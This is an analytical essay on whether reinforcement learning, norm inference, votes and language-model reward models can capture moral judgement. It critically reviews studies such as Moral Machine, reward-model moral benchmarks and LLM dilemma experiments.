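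Designers could fix the robot in the lobby by recording in its state where it came from. Kasenberg and colleagues reply that designers can't know in advance which parts of the past a norm will make relevant, unless they practically know the norm already. If the state recorded everything, the robot would never be in the same state twice, so it couldn't generalise. But they accept that a learner could learn what to remember, perhaps with a recurrent neural network, although people might not be able to interpret its memory. The argument therefore applies to small states designed by hand, but not to every model that learns from examples.

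Kasenberg and colleagues instead propose norm inference, which searches for a short logical statement that fits the demonstrations much better than it fits random behaviour. For the care robot, this could be "after consent, give care until the patient withdraws it, and then stop until the patient consents again". The method then tracks only as much of the past as it needs to check the statement. But the search is slow, and Kasenberg and colleagues don't report running it on the consent problem. They tested it on demonstrators with random rewards and no norms, in 50 trials on a small grid. In many cases, the method earned about as much reward as the demonstrators.

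Learning explicit norms from behaviour also runs into the problem of identifiability. In *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning*, Scheutz and Little describe a learner that labels an action obligatory if it is the only one demonstrators took in a given state. If they took several, it labels those permissible, and it labels all other actions forbidden. In a simulated supermarket, the learner found an obligatory action on 278 of the 349 squares from which it might have to walk to the shopping baskets. Many of these actions are probably just efficient ways to walk, and Scheutz and Little acknowledge that their method can't distinguish efficient actions from obligatory ones. The demonstrator was a program they had trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, with a penalty of 50 points for each norm violation. A reward function was enough to produce good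 behaviour in this case, but it couldn't supply a norm to justify that behaviour.

Kasenberg and Scheutz (2018) reintroduce numbers to resolve conflicts between norms. In *Inverse Norm Conflict Resolution*, they give each norm a weight and penalise the agent by that weight for every step on which it suspends the norm. If one norm has a weight of 10 and another a weight of 1, then without discounting, breaking the minor norm for 11 steps is worse than breaking the major one for one step. The agent can again trade violations of one norm against violations of another at a fixed rate. Explicit norms can also be too rigid. Arnold and Scheutz warn in *Understanding the spirit of a norm* that a strict reading of a norm can miss its purpose. For example, a robot that obeys "never make a noise near the bedrooms" will stay silent during a fire.

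### Better and worse, right and wrong

In *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, Knoks and Slavkovik (2026) ask which moral terms can apply to which parts of a reinforcement learning system. They use metanormative theory, which studies the basic concepts that morality shares with other areas with standards, such as self-interest.

Good and bad come in degrees, and some things are neither, but on the account Knoks and Slavkovik use, every action is either right or wrong. A reward can be higher, lower or zero, so it can express better and worse, but it can't itself be right or wrong.

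A reward could also stand for a reason, with a positive number as a reason for an action and a negative one as a reason against it. Knoks and Slavkovik see two problems with this. An action usually has several reasons for and against it but gets only one reward. Reasons also come in different kinds, such as promises and harms, which we can't always add up like numbers.

Suppose you have promised to meet a friend for dinner, but on the way you see a child drowning. You should save the child, but you still owe your friend an apology because the promise still matters. If a reward function adds 100 points for the rescue and subtracts 5 for breaking the promise, the total is 95. A slightly less important rescue that broke no promise could also score 95, so we can't tell from the total whether anyone is owed an apology.

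A similar difficulty arises if rewards stand for goodness. Running is uncomfortable but healthy, while smoking is pleasant but unhealthy. A single reward can't represent either activity as good in one respect and bad in another.

This is a serious problem if all we have is the total. But in a weighted sum, we can look at the terms before adding them and see both the 100 and the −5. The voter models for Moral Machine have this form, but a neural network that outputs only a score doesn't.

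Knoks and Slavkovik use their account to assess earlier proposals. One is *Reinforcement Learning As a Framework for Ethical Decision Making* (Abel, MacGlashan and Littman, 2016), which treats the true moral standard as a hidden fact that the agent has to discover. Abel and colleagues point out that systems built on fixed rules need all the rules in advance and can't handle uncertainty about ethics.

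In one of their examples, Cake or Death, the agent doesn't know whether the ethical action is to bake people a cake or to kill them. Baking earns 1 point if baking is ethical, killing earns 3 if killing is ethical, and every other outcome earns nothing. The agent can also ask which action is ethical before it acts. If both possibilities are equally likely, the average rewards without discounting are

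bake: 0.5 × 1 = 0.5

kill: 0.5 × 3 = 1.5

ask first: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2

so the agent asks. Knoks and Slavkovik approve of the separate ethical reward, because it gives us a standard for calling a policy moral or immoral. But by that standard, killing is the right thing to do in one of the two cases. They also argue that the agent's policy is moral only incidentally, because Abel and colleagues call it sensible for maximising expected reward.

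Oddly, these numbers would also lead an agent that couldn't ask to kill, because it loses no points for killing people wrongly. Subtracting 100 points for a wrongful killing would lower the average for killing to −48.5, so the fault is in the example rather than in the framework.

Knoks and Slavkovik are harsher about the Pac-Man agent, which switched between a policy for scoring points and one that spared ghosts. The reward function that IRL learned for the second policy also gives points for eating dots, so it mixes success in the game with a supposedly moral penalty. They conclude that we have no principled basis for calling the agent's behaviour moral or immoral. That seems too strong for a reward function with only four weights, because we can read the weight on eating ghosts separately. Their objection would be more convincing if a neural network had learned the reward.

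### Could a different structure help?

In Knoks and Slavkovik's account, no single reward can be right or wrong, but an action can count as right or wrong depending on whether it belongs to the policy that maximises the moral reward. This makes morality very demanding, because taking a route that scores 9.9 is wrong if the most considerate route scores 10.

Designers can avoid this by making several actions equally good. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that for any list of permitted actions in each state, some reward function makes those actions optimal. For example, it could give 1 point for every permitted action and 0 for anything else. A reward function can therefore express that an action is forbidden, as long as we can decide what is forbidden separately for each state.

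Some moral rules can't be applied one state at a time. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proves that no reward function of the usual kind can capture certain sets of acceptable behaviours. For instance, fairness might allow the robot to ring everyone's doorbell or nobody's, but not only some. If both acceptable policies earn the highest possible total, ringing and not ringing must be equally good at every door, so ringing only on the upper floors would earn just as much. As in the lobby, the designer can solve this by having the state record what the robot did earlier.

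Skalse and Abate usually set a stricter standard. They want the reward function to rank all policies correctly, because a learner in a complex environment may never find the best one. They prove that a single reward function can combine several rewards into such a ranking only if the combination amounts to a weighted sum. It therefore generally can't express a rule that one value has strict priority over another, or that an agent should maximise one value while keeping another above a minimum. It also usually can't express requirements about what an agent *could* do, such as always being able to return to where it started.

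A reward function can't express the rule that safety has strict priority over speed. If a robot loses a million points for injuring someone and 1 point for each minute, it will accept a 1 in 200,000 chance of an injury to save ten minutes, because the risk subtracts 5 points on average and the delay would subtract 10. With a larger penalty, the robot would accept only smaller risks, but it would still accept some. But a robot that gave safety strict priority would wait for hours to remove a one-in-a-billion risk of injury. Most people would not want that, so here the reward function may be closer to ordinary morality than the strict rule is.

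Another reply is to keep several moral rewards separate. Knoks and Slavkovik prefer this approach because an action can then be good in one respect and bad in another. They find it in work by Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, who put the values in a fixed order. But no fixed order between helping and keeping promises is right in every case. Saving a drowning child matters more than keeping a promise to have dinner, while keeping a promise to deliver somebody's inhaler matters more than helping a neighbour carry shopping. Knoks and Slavkovik also object that one of the supposedly ethical values is the agent's own achievement, which can rank above other values. Without a fixed order, designers need a common scale, and *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* points out that it is often unclear how to construct one for different ethical theories.

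Designers can also leave the task's reward unchanged and restrict how the agent pursues it. Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein, in *Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making*, propose systems that complete their task while following a separate ethical framework. This distinguishes forbidden actions from those that only reduce the reward, but someone has to supply the framework.

Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, has an agent learn the reasons themselves. Her robot has to deliver a package across a narrow bridge. It can learn that someone in the water is a reason to attempt a rescue, and that someone on the bridge is a reason not to push past them. A moral judge, such as a group of people with a stake in the system, corrects the robot's behaviour case by case and names the reason it missed. The robot also learns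 which obligation has priority when it can't meet both. It still uses ordinary reinforcement learning to learn how to carry out a rescue.

Dargasz suggests that a robot that pushed someone off the bridge to reach a drowning person would arguably be reasoning soundly if it had learned to put rescue first. Many people would disagree, but they could see which priority they disagreed with and ask the judge to correct it, which is much harder with a single learned score. Her system also learns from examples, so the lack of reasons in a reward signal is not a limitation of learning from examples in general.

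### From what people think to what is right

Even if a machine recorded everybody's norms and reasons perfectly, it would still only have a record of what people think. Consider this argument:

1. Most Moral Machine visitors spare younger people.
2. Therefore, self-driving cars ought to spare younger people.

The conclusion follows only if we add another premise, such as "cars ought to do what most visitors prefer". This premise is a moral claim, and no number of answers to the dilemmas can establish it. Asking visitors whether they accept it would help only if we already assumed that their answers settle moral questions.

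This gap between "is" and "ought" affects every model that learns only from examples, including the ones that learn explicit norms. More answers and better features would make the "is" statement more accurate, but they wouldn't supply the premise needed to reach the "ought". Dargasz's moral judge doesn't supply it either, because the judge could be wrong.

IRL can also learn bad behaviour from the agent it observes. In Arnold and colleagues' original shop, the trinket costs $30 and is worth $60 to the agent, and getting caught stealing subtracts about 100 points. If the chance of getting caught is 10%, stealing is worth an average of 60 − 10 = 50 points, while buying is worth 30. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent learns to steal, and an IRL algorithm that watches this agent learns the same thing. Arnold and colleagues acknowledge that any method that learns morality by observation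 has this problem. They add that IRL makes it harder to correct the mistake afterwards, for example by talking to the machine.

Learning what people would want if they had accurate beliefs would correct some mistakes, but residents who know that the cleaners are asleep may still not care.

Other criticisms are specific to Moral Machine. Its visitors judged one crash at a time, but a carmaker has to choose a policy for a whole fleet. Suppose the delivery robot has to wake either flat 3 or flat 12 every night. For a single night, most residents choose flat 3, because its resident gets back to sleep more quickly. If the robot follows this judgement, it wakes the same person 365 times a year. The residents might well prefer it to alternate if asked about the whole year. Researchers could deal with this by asking people to judge policies as well as individual cases.

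The website also recorded answers without asking people to defend them. Philosophers who use a dilemma to test a principle may reject the principle because their first answer seems obvious, or change that answer because they find the principle convincing. A vote on first answers leaves out this reconsideration, though other ways of collecting judgements could include it, such as having people write their own rules, as the food charity's participants did.

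A more basic criticism is that some preferences shouldn't influence the result at all. For example, Moral Machine visitors preferred to save people of high social status, and the more accurately a model predicts that preference, the worse the car's decisions become. Designers can remove social status from the model, but to decide which features to remove, they need a moral standard that doesn't simply come from the same votes. The same problem affects any model that learns from people with prejudices.

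### Why count votes anyway?

Noothigattu and colleagues turned to votes because ethicists haven't agreed on principles, and Dargasz also starts from the lack of a widely accepted ethical theory.

People often agree on reasons without agreeing on a moral theory. Knoks and Slavkovik give the example of donating to Doctors Without Borders. A utilitarian and a follower of Kant may both accept that people's deaths are a reason to donate, the utilitarian because death is a bad consequence and the Kantian out of respect for human dignity. The members of Germany's ethics commission could likewise rule out discrimination by age or sex without settling on a theory. Disagreement between theories therefore doesn't show that we have to vote on everything. The principle that machines should follow the majority is also controversial, so we can't adopt it by default.

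Another defence is Conitzer and colleagues' suggestion that individual mistakes may cancel out. If 101 people independently answer a yes-or-no moral question and each has a 60% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. But if each has only a 40% chance, the majority will be right about 2% of the time. We can't determine from the calculation which of these situations we are in.

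This defence also assumes that there is a right answer that people can be mistaken about, so anyone who accepts it must also accept that the vote doesn't determine what is right. The same is true of any other way of combining judgements, including averaging learned reward functions.

The strongest defence is the more modest claim that somebody still has to choose when the law and agreed principles leave several options open, and a vote may be fairer than leaving the choice to a programmer. If the residents vote on whether the robot should start its rounds at seven or eight in the morning, nobody thinks they are discovering the morally correct time. Those who lose can accept the result because they had a say. Noothigattu and colleagues also meant the vote as a fallback of this kind.

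On this view, the vote matters as a fair procedure, so it matters who takes part and whether they know what they are deciding. Moral Machine does poorly on both. Rules like the German commission's also already settle several of the website's dilemmas, so the gaps left by law and principle may be much smaller than its list suggests.

The residents have a better claim to decide how the robot behaves, since they live with it and can vote again if they dislike the result. But the cleaners in the basement don't have a vote, and a majority vote by the residents can't make it acceptable to wake them every night.

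## Do the reward models behind language models track moral judgement?

Developers of language models also use people's choices to decide how a system should behave, but the choices are between pieces of text. Suppose a resident asks a chatbot whether it's all right to vacuum at eleven at night. A rater reads two answers, one telling the resident to go ahead and the other suggesting waiting until morning because the neighbours are asleep, and picks the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a reward model, and then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

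The reward model gives each answer a score, r. The usual formula for the probability that a rater picks answer A over answer B is

1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

A lead of 1 point means a 73% chance, and a lead of 2 points means 88%.

This is the logistic version of the voter model for moral dilemmas, and developers fit it the same way. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) fits the same formula to Moral Machine answers, with 24 weights for each of 137 countries. In that model, the designers chose the features in advance. A reward model receives only text, so it has to learn that sleeping neighbours matter. It can learn considerations that no designer listed, but it can also learn to prefer long answers, and nobody can directly read off how much weight it gives to sleep. Developers usually pool all the raters' choices, so the problems of pooled comparisons apply here too.

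IRL and reward models learn from different evidence. When the porter takes the lift, an IRL algorithm has to assume which other routes the porter considered and where they would have led, whereas a reward model's developers know which two answers the rater saw. But the rater gives up nothing by choosing an answer, unlike the porter who takes a detour. The rater also judges whether an answer is accurate, clear and polite, so the score only partly reflects moral judgement.

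### Scoring moral stories

The most direct test comes from Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*. They paired morally better texts with worse ones, using labels people had already given them, and checked which text in each pair scored higher. Random guessing would be right half the time. They tested 27 models and closely studied five well-known open reward models with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

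In one story from a collection called Moral Stories, Jerry is late for work and can't find his toothbrush, but he sees his partner's. He buys a new one in one version and uses hers in the other. The researchers didn't give the models the norm that people should use only their own toothbrush. Across 1,000 such pairs, the five reward models scored the better version higher 88.0% to 95.1% of the time.

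But each story also includes what happens next. Jerry gets to work on time and a colleague compliments him on his teeth if he buys a toothbrush, but he loses his girlfriend and his home if he borrows one. If good behaviour usually leads to a happy ending in these stories, a model that rated them only on how happily they end would also score well.

The second collection, ETHICS, gave 24,920 pairs of five types:

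| Type | What each pair contrasts | Accuracy of the five models |
|---|---|---|
| Virtue | A character trait that fits someone's behaviour and one that doesn't | 92.9–97.7% |
| Deontology | A reasonable and an unreasonable excuse | 86.1–94.4% |
| Justice | A reasonable and an unreasonable claim about fairness | 83.5–90.5% |
| Commonsense | An acceptable and an unacceptable action | 48.3–72.1% |
| Utilitarianism | A more and a less pleasant situation | 42.1–56.1% |

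Ghazaryan and Dönmez traced most of the poor results to how they had posed the questions, so the results don't establish that reward models track duties but not consequences. For the commonsense pairs, they asked whether "the following action" was morally acceptable and scored a description of an action as the reply. A description doesn't answer a yes-or-no question, so neither description in a pair was a good reply. About half of these pairs also joined two unrelated stories.

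They then asked for a description of a morally acceptable action and used only properly matched pairs. Accuracy on the standard test items rose from a range of 39.4–89.3% to 95.9–99.6%. A similar change raised accuracy on the utilitarian pairs to 69.3–78.7%.

The new wording also changes what the test measures. If the prompt asks for an acceptable action, a description of theft is a bad reply because it ignores the request. The high scores show that the models can recognise acceptable behaviour, but not that they favour it when the prompt doesn't ask for it. Despite its happy endings, Moral Stories comes closer to testing whether they do.

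The questions are also easy for people. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026) explains that ETHICS excludes ambiguous items, for example by requiring four out of five people to agree. The long commonsense items come from a Reddit forum where people describe their own conflicts and ask who was in the wrong. These posts look much more like the problems people bring to a chatbot than the toothbrush example does. Even with the better prompt, an acceptable post outscored an unacceptable one only 51% to 66% of the time.

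### Does a better reward model have better morals?

Developers usually compare reward models on RewardBench, which covers chat, reasoning and safety. Among the 24 models with published scores, those that ranked higher on RewardBench also tended to rank higher on ETHICS (a correlation of 0.78, where 1 would mean the same order) and on Moral Stories (0.76).

But 11 of these were language models that developers had trained directly on comparisons, and the researchers derived scores from the probabilities these models gave to each text. Among the 13 dedicated reward models, the correlations fell to 0.53 and 0.28, and neither was statistically significant. The model with the second-highest RewardBench score got only 64.9% on Moral Stories, while a much smaller model from the same developer got 91.3%. RewardBench can separate weak models from strong ones, but it doesn't reliably show which of two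 strong models handles moral questions better.

An average across topics can also hide a prejudice. Ghazaryan and Dönmez had the models score stereotypical sentences against sentences that contradicted the stereotype. The smaller model from that developer preferred gender stereotypes 64% of the time and religious ones only 40% of the time, but its overall rate was a near-neutral 51%. Of the 16 dedicated reward models in the full pool, 12 significantly preferred gender stereotypes and none significantly preferred the opposite. The exact figures depend on the prompt, since an added instruction changed 13% to 23% of the five main models' decisions.

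### A car that learned from two people

If a reward model learns what raters prefer, a system trained on it could depart from the principle its designers intended. Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *The Ethical Decision Head*, argue that this happened to their simulated self-driving car. When braking can't prevent a collision, their program chooses whether the car stays on course, swerves left or swerves right. They wrote 200 scenarios and kept 40 for testing. For each scenario, a rulebook gave the utilitarian answer, the action that would hit the fewest pedestrians.

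Human raters then compared pairs of simulated decisions and picked the more ethical one. The car's reward gave 70% of the weight to a reward model trained on these choices and 30% to a hand-written safety score. The trained car gave the utilitarian answer in 17 of the 40 test scenarios (42.5%). Without the human feedback, a car trained directly on the simulation's own reward reached a peak accuracy of 90.3%.

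The two figures are far apart, but they can't come from the same test. With 40 scenarios, 36 correct answers would be 90.0% and 37 would be 92.5%, so no single run could score 90.3%. The second figure is also a peak score, while the first is from the end of training.

Mbrice and colleagues conclude that the raters rewarded self-sacrifice over saving the most people, and that the car learned ethics "as humans live it". There were only two raters, both from a college population and without training in ethics. The researchers acknowledge that their findings apply only to this pair, but the evidence is weak even for these two people.

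The trained car never swerved left, although that was the right answer in 100 of the 200 scenarios. It therefore could not have scored above 50% on the full set, and a car that always swerved left would have done at least as well. The researchers suggest that a reluctance to cause harm by acting is part of the explanation. That might keep a car on course, but it can't explain why the car swerved right but never left, unless the scenarios put different things on the two sides.

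Self-sacrifice is also a puzzling explanation. The rulebook counts only pedestrians, so a car that sacrificed its passengers to save pedestrians should have matched the rulebook more often, not less.

The paper's training curves suggest a simpler explanation. The reward model's score levelled off while the car's results by the utilitarian standard kept getting worse, which the researchers describe as overfitting to noise in the human feedback. If they are right, the car may have learned the reward model's mistakes rather than the raters' morals. Mbrice and colleagues don't report how often the raters favoured self-sacrifice or how well the reward model predicted choices it had not seen, and we would need both to tell the two explanations apart. They could also test this by swapping left and right in every scenario, since a car with a moral preference should then swerve the other way.

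The researchers also trained a "Kantian" car, whose correct answer was always to stay on course. It succeeded, but a program that ignored the road would have succeeded too. The researchers accept this and use the result only to check that the training worked.

### Language models at the Moral Machine

Language models answer moral questions for their users, so researchers have put the Moral Machine dilemmas to them. *The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2023) measured four models' preferences in the same way as people's. Stewart-Williams reports in *AI Ghosts in the Moral Machine* that the models generally spared more people over fewer, humans over pets, the young over the old, and women over men, as visitors to the Moral Machine website had. But Takemoto found that the models leaned towards more uncompromising decisions than people did.

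Ahmad and Takemoto (2024) extended the test to 52 models. The newest replication, *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026), appeared in January, before the current generation of models. It finds that larger models come closer to the human averages, following a power law, so multiplying a model's size by a given factor shrinks its distance from those averages by a fixed percentage. The pattern held after the researchers controlled for model family and reasoning ability.

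However, a model's distance from the human average doesn't show the direction in which it differs. Moral Machine visitors spared the young about 74.5% of the time and the old about 25.5%, a gap of 49 percentage points. A model that always spares the young has a gap of 100 points, and one that is nearly indifferent to age might have a gap of −2. Both are 51 points from the human gap, but the first never saves the older group and the second saves it about half the time.

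Testing whether a model predicts people's answers can even favour the extreme model. If a model always spares the young, it matches a randomly chosen person 74.5% of the time. Suppose another model's answers vary exactly as people's do. It matches that person only when both spare the young or both spare the old, which happens

0.745² + 0.255² = 62%

of the time. The model that represents the population perfectly gets the lower score.

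Training on a reward model can produce such extreme answers even if the reward model is accurate. Suppose 75% of raters prefer an answer that spares a child, so that its score is ln 3, or 1.10 points, higher than the alternative's. A language model that simply maximised its score would give this answer every time. Developers usually also penalise the model for moving away from its original behaviour. With the standard penalty, the best odds of giving the preferred answer are

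(original odds) × e^(1.10/β)

where β is the strength of the penalty. If the original odds are even and β is 1, the model spares the child 75% of the time, just as the raters would. If β is 0.1, the odds are 3¹⁰ to 1, or 59,049 to 1. A clear but far from unanimous majority has become a near certainty.

Newer models do seem more decisive. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) looked at choices about whether to break a moral rule. An older model, Llama 2, often gave the rule-breaking action a probability between 25% and 75%, while newer and larger models such as GPT-5.1 usually gave it one close to 0% or 100%. The paper suggests that preference training is the likely cause, which fits the calculation, but newer models also differ from older ones in many other ways. *ABHBench* (2026) finds that models are more consistent on moral choices than on non-moral ones.

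Consistency that would be a virtue in one person can hide disagreement in a chatbot, which may answer the same question for millions of people. Even if a quarter of them would have saved the older group, none of them will hear that answer. *Position* (2026), a paper on how researchers evaluate AI moral reasoning, reports that newer benchmarks test whether models capture the spread of moral opinion instead of giving one response.

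In *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (2025), Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues compared models with Moral Machine respondents and found that the match also varied with the language of the question. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) tested whether the language models behind social robots can identify which countries have weaker preferences than others. It rescaled each preference so that the country where it is weakest scores 0. Japan scores 0 for sparing the larger group, yet Japanese respondents still spared it about 69% of the time, so a model that took the 0 to mean indifference would badly underestimate that preference.

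### Kidneys, coins and handing over

Researchers at Penn State gave chatbots the same choices between kidney patients that people had faced in earlier studies. Fetzer's *Who gets the kidney?* (2026) reports that the chatbots weighed the patients' attributes differently from people. ETV Bharat's *Who Gets The Kidney?* (2026) quotes Hadi Hosseini, who led the study, as saying that the chatbots fixated on one factor, such as drinking, while people balanced several. Some questions also included the option of tossing a coin. People often express indecision about such patients, but the chatbots almost never expressed any.

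*Act or Escalate?* (2026) gave other models, including the recent Qwen3.5, Moral Machine dilemmas and let them escalate the decision instead of choosing. They escalated between 68% and 100% of the time. The paper takes this as a sign that they recognise how uncertain the dilemmas are. But they may simply have learned to hand over any case involving deaths, since a model that recognised a close call should also sometimes choose to flip a coin. The answers depend heavily on the options offered, as they did for the people who could choose to treat men and women equally.

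Recent models agree with people more often than not on other dilemmas. In *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026), models matched people's intuitive votes between 62% and 88% of the time, and their more deliberate votes about as often. Claude Sonnet 4.6 matched 77% of the intuitive votes and 78% of the deliberate ones on about 100 dilemmas, a difference too small to suggest that it follows people's considered judgements more closely than their first reactions.

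### Moral scores without human labels

Alizadeh and colleagues tried to do without the raters. They started with base models, which have learned to predict text but have had no training on people's preferences, and used an algorithm called Internal Coherence Maximization to draw moral judgements out of them. The algorithm labels claims such as "It's polite to quit a job with no notice" as true or false:

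1. Give a few claims random labels.
2. Pick a claim and propose a label for it, using the base model and the other labelled claims.
3. Resolve contradictions, such as labelling A better than B and also B better than A.
4. Keep the change if the labels as a whole now predict one another better, with fewer contradictions. Occasionally keep a worse set, so that the search doesn't get stuck.
5. Return to step 2.

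On a sample from Norm Bank, a collection of about 1.7 million crowdsourced moral judgements, the labels from all four base models agreed with people's at least 81% of the time. The base models did better than the chat versions of the same models. On ETHICS, one small model's commonsense labels went from 67% correct to 96%, but its utilitarian labels only went from 49% to 60%.

Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the weak utilitarian results to the difficulty of weighing consequences for different people. But the task is to say which of two situations is more pleasant. In one item, both situations are an afternoon of hide-and-seek with a younger brother, who either giggles every time he gets caught or gets tired enough to nap without whining. A wrong answer there is little evidence about utilitarian reasoning.

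The method also produced a reward model. The algorithm labelled 4,000 of about 199,000 examples. A first reward model, trained on these, labelled the rest, and the final reward model was trained on the whole set. It agreed with human labels 71.3% to 75.4% of the time, close to the rate for a reward model trained on human labels.

The labels still depend on human judgement, because the base models learned from text that people wrote, and the labels reflect the views of whoever wrote a lot of it. Norm Bank and ETHICS are also public, so the base models may have been trained on some of the answers.

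Alizadeh and colleagues also still judge the method by people's labels, counting any disagreement as an error by the algorithm. If most annotators had overlooked the cleaners in the basement and the algorithm had not, its accuracy score would go down. A test like this can show that the algorithm reproduces people's judgements cheaply, but not that it corrects them.

Coherence can't replace that check, because the labels would be just as consistent if we reversed every one, so that cruelty became acceptable and kindness wrong. Only what the base model has learned about words like "wrong" favours one version over the other. Similarly, only extra assumptions could rule out the possibility that a porter wants to wake everybody and always fails.

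Alizadeh and colleagues also checked models against a stated principle, using a test adapted from earlier research on Delphi, a system trained on Norm Bank. The test combines 38 statements based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 groups of people to see whether a model affirms the same rights for everyone. Base models failed in 12.0% of cases, chat models in 9.9%, and the algorithm's labels in 4.1%. This standard doesn't depend on a vote by annotators, but half the statements are worded as descriptions of the world. If a model denies that people from North Korea are entitled to a fair hearing before an independent tribunal, it may be describing North Korea's courts rather than approving of them. All the models failed much less often when the statements used "should" and so called for a moral judgement.
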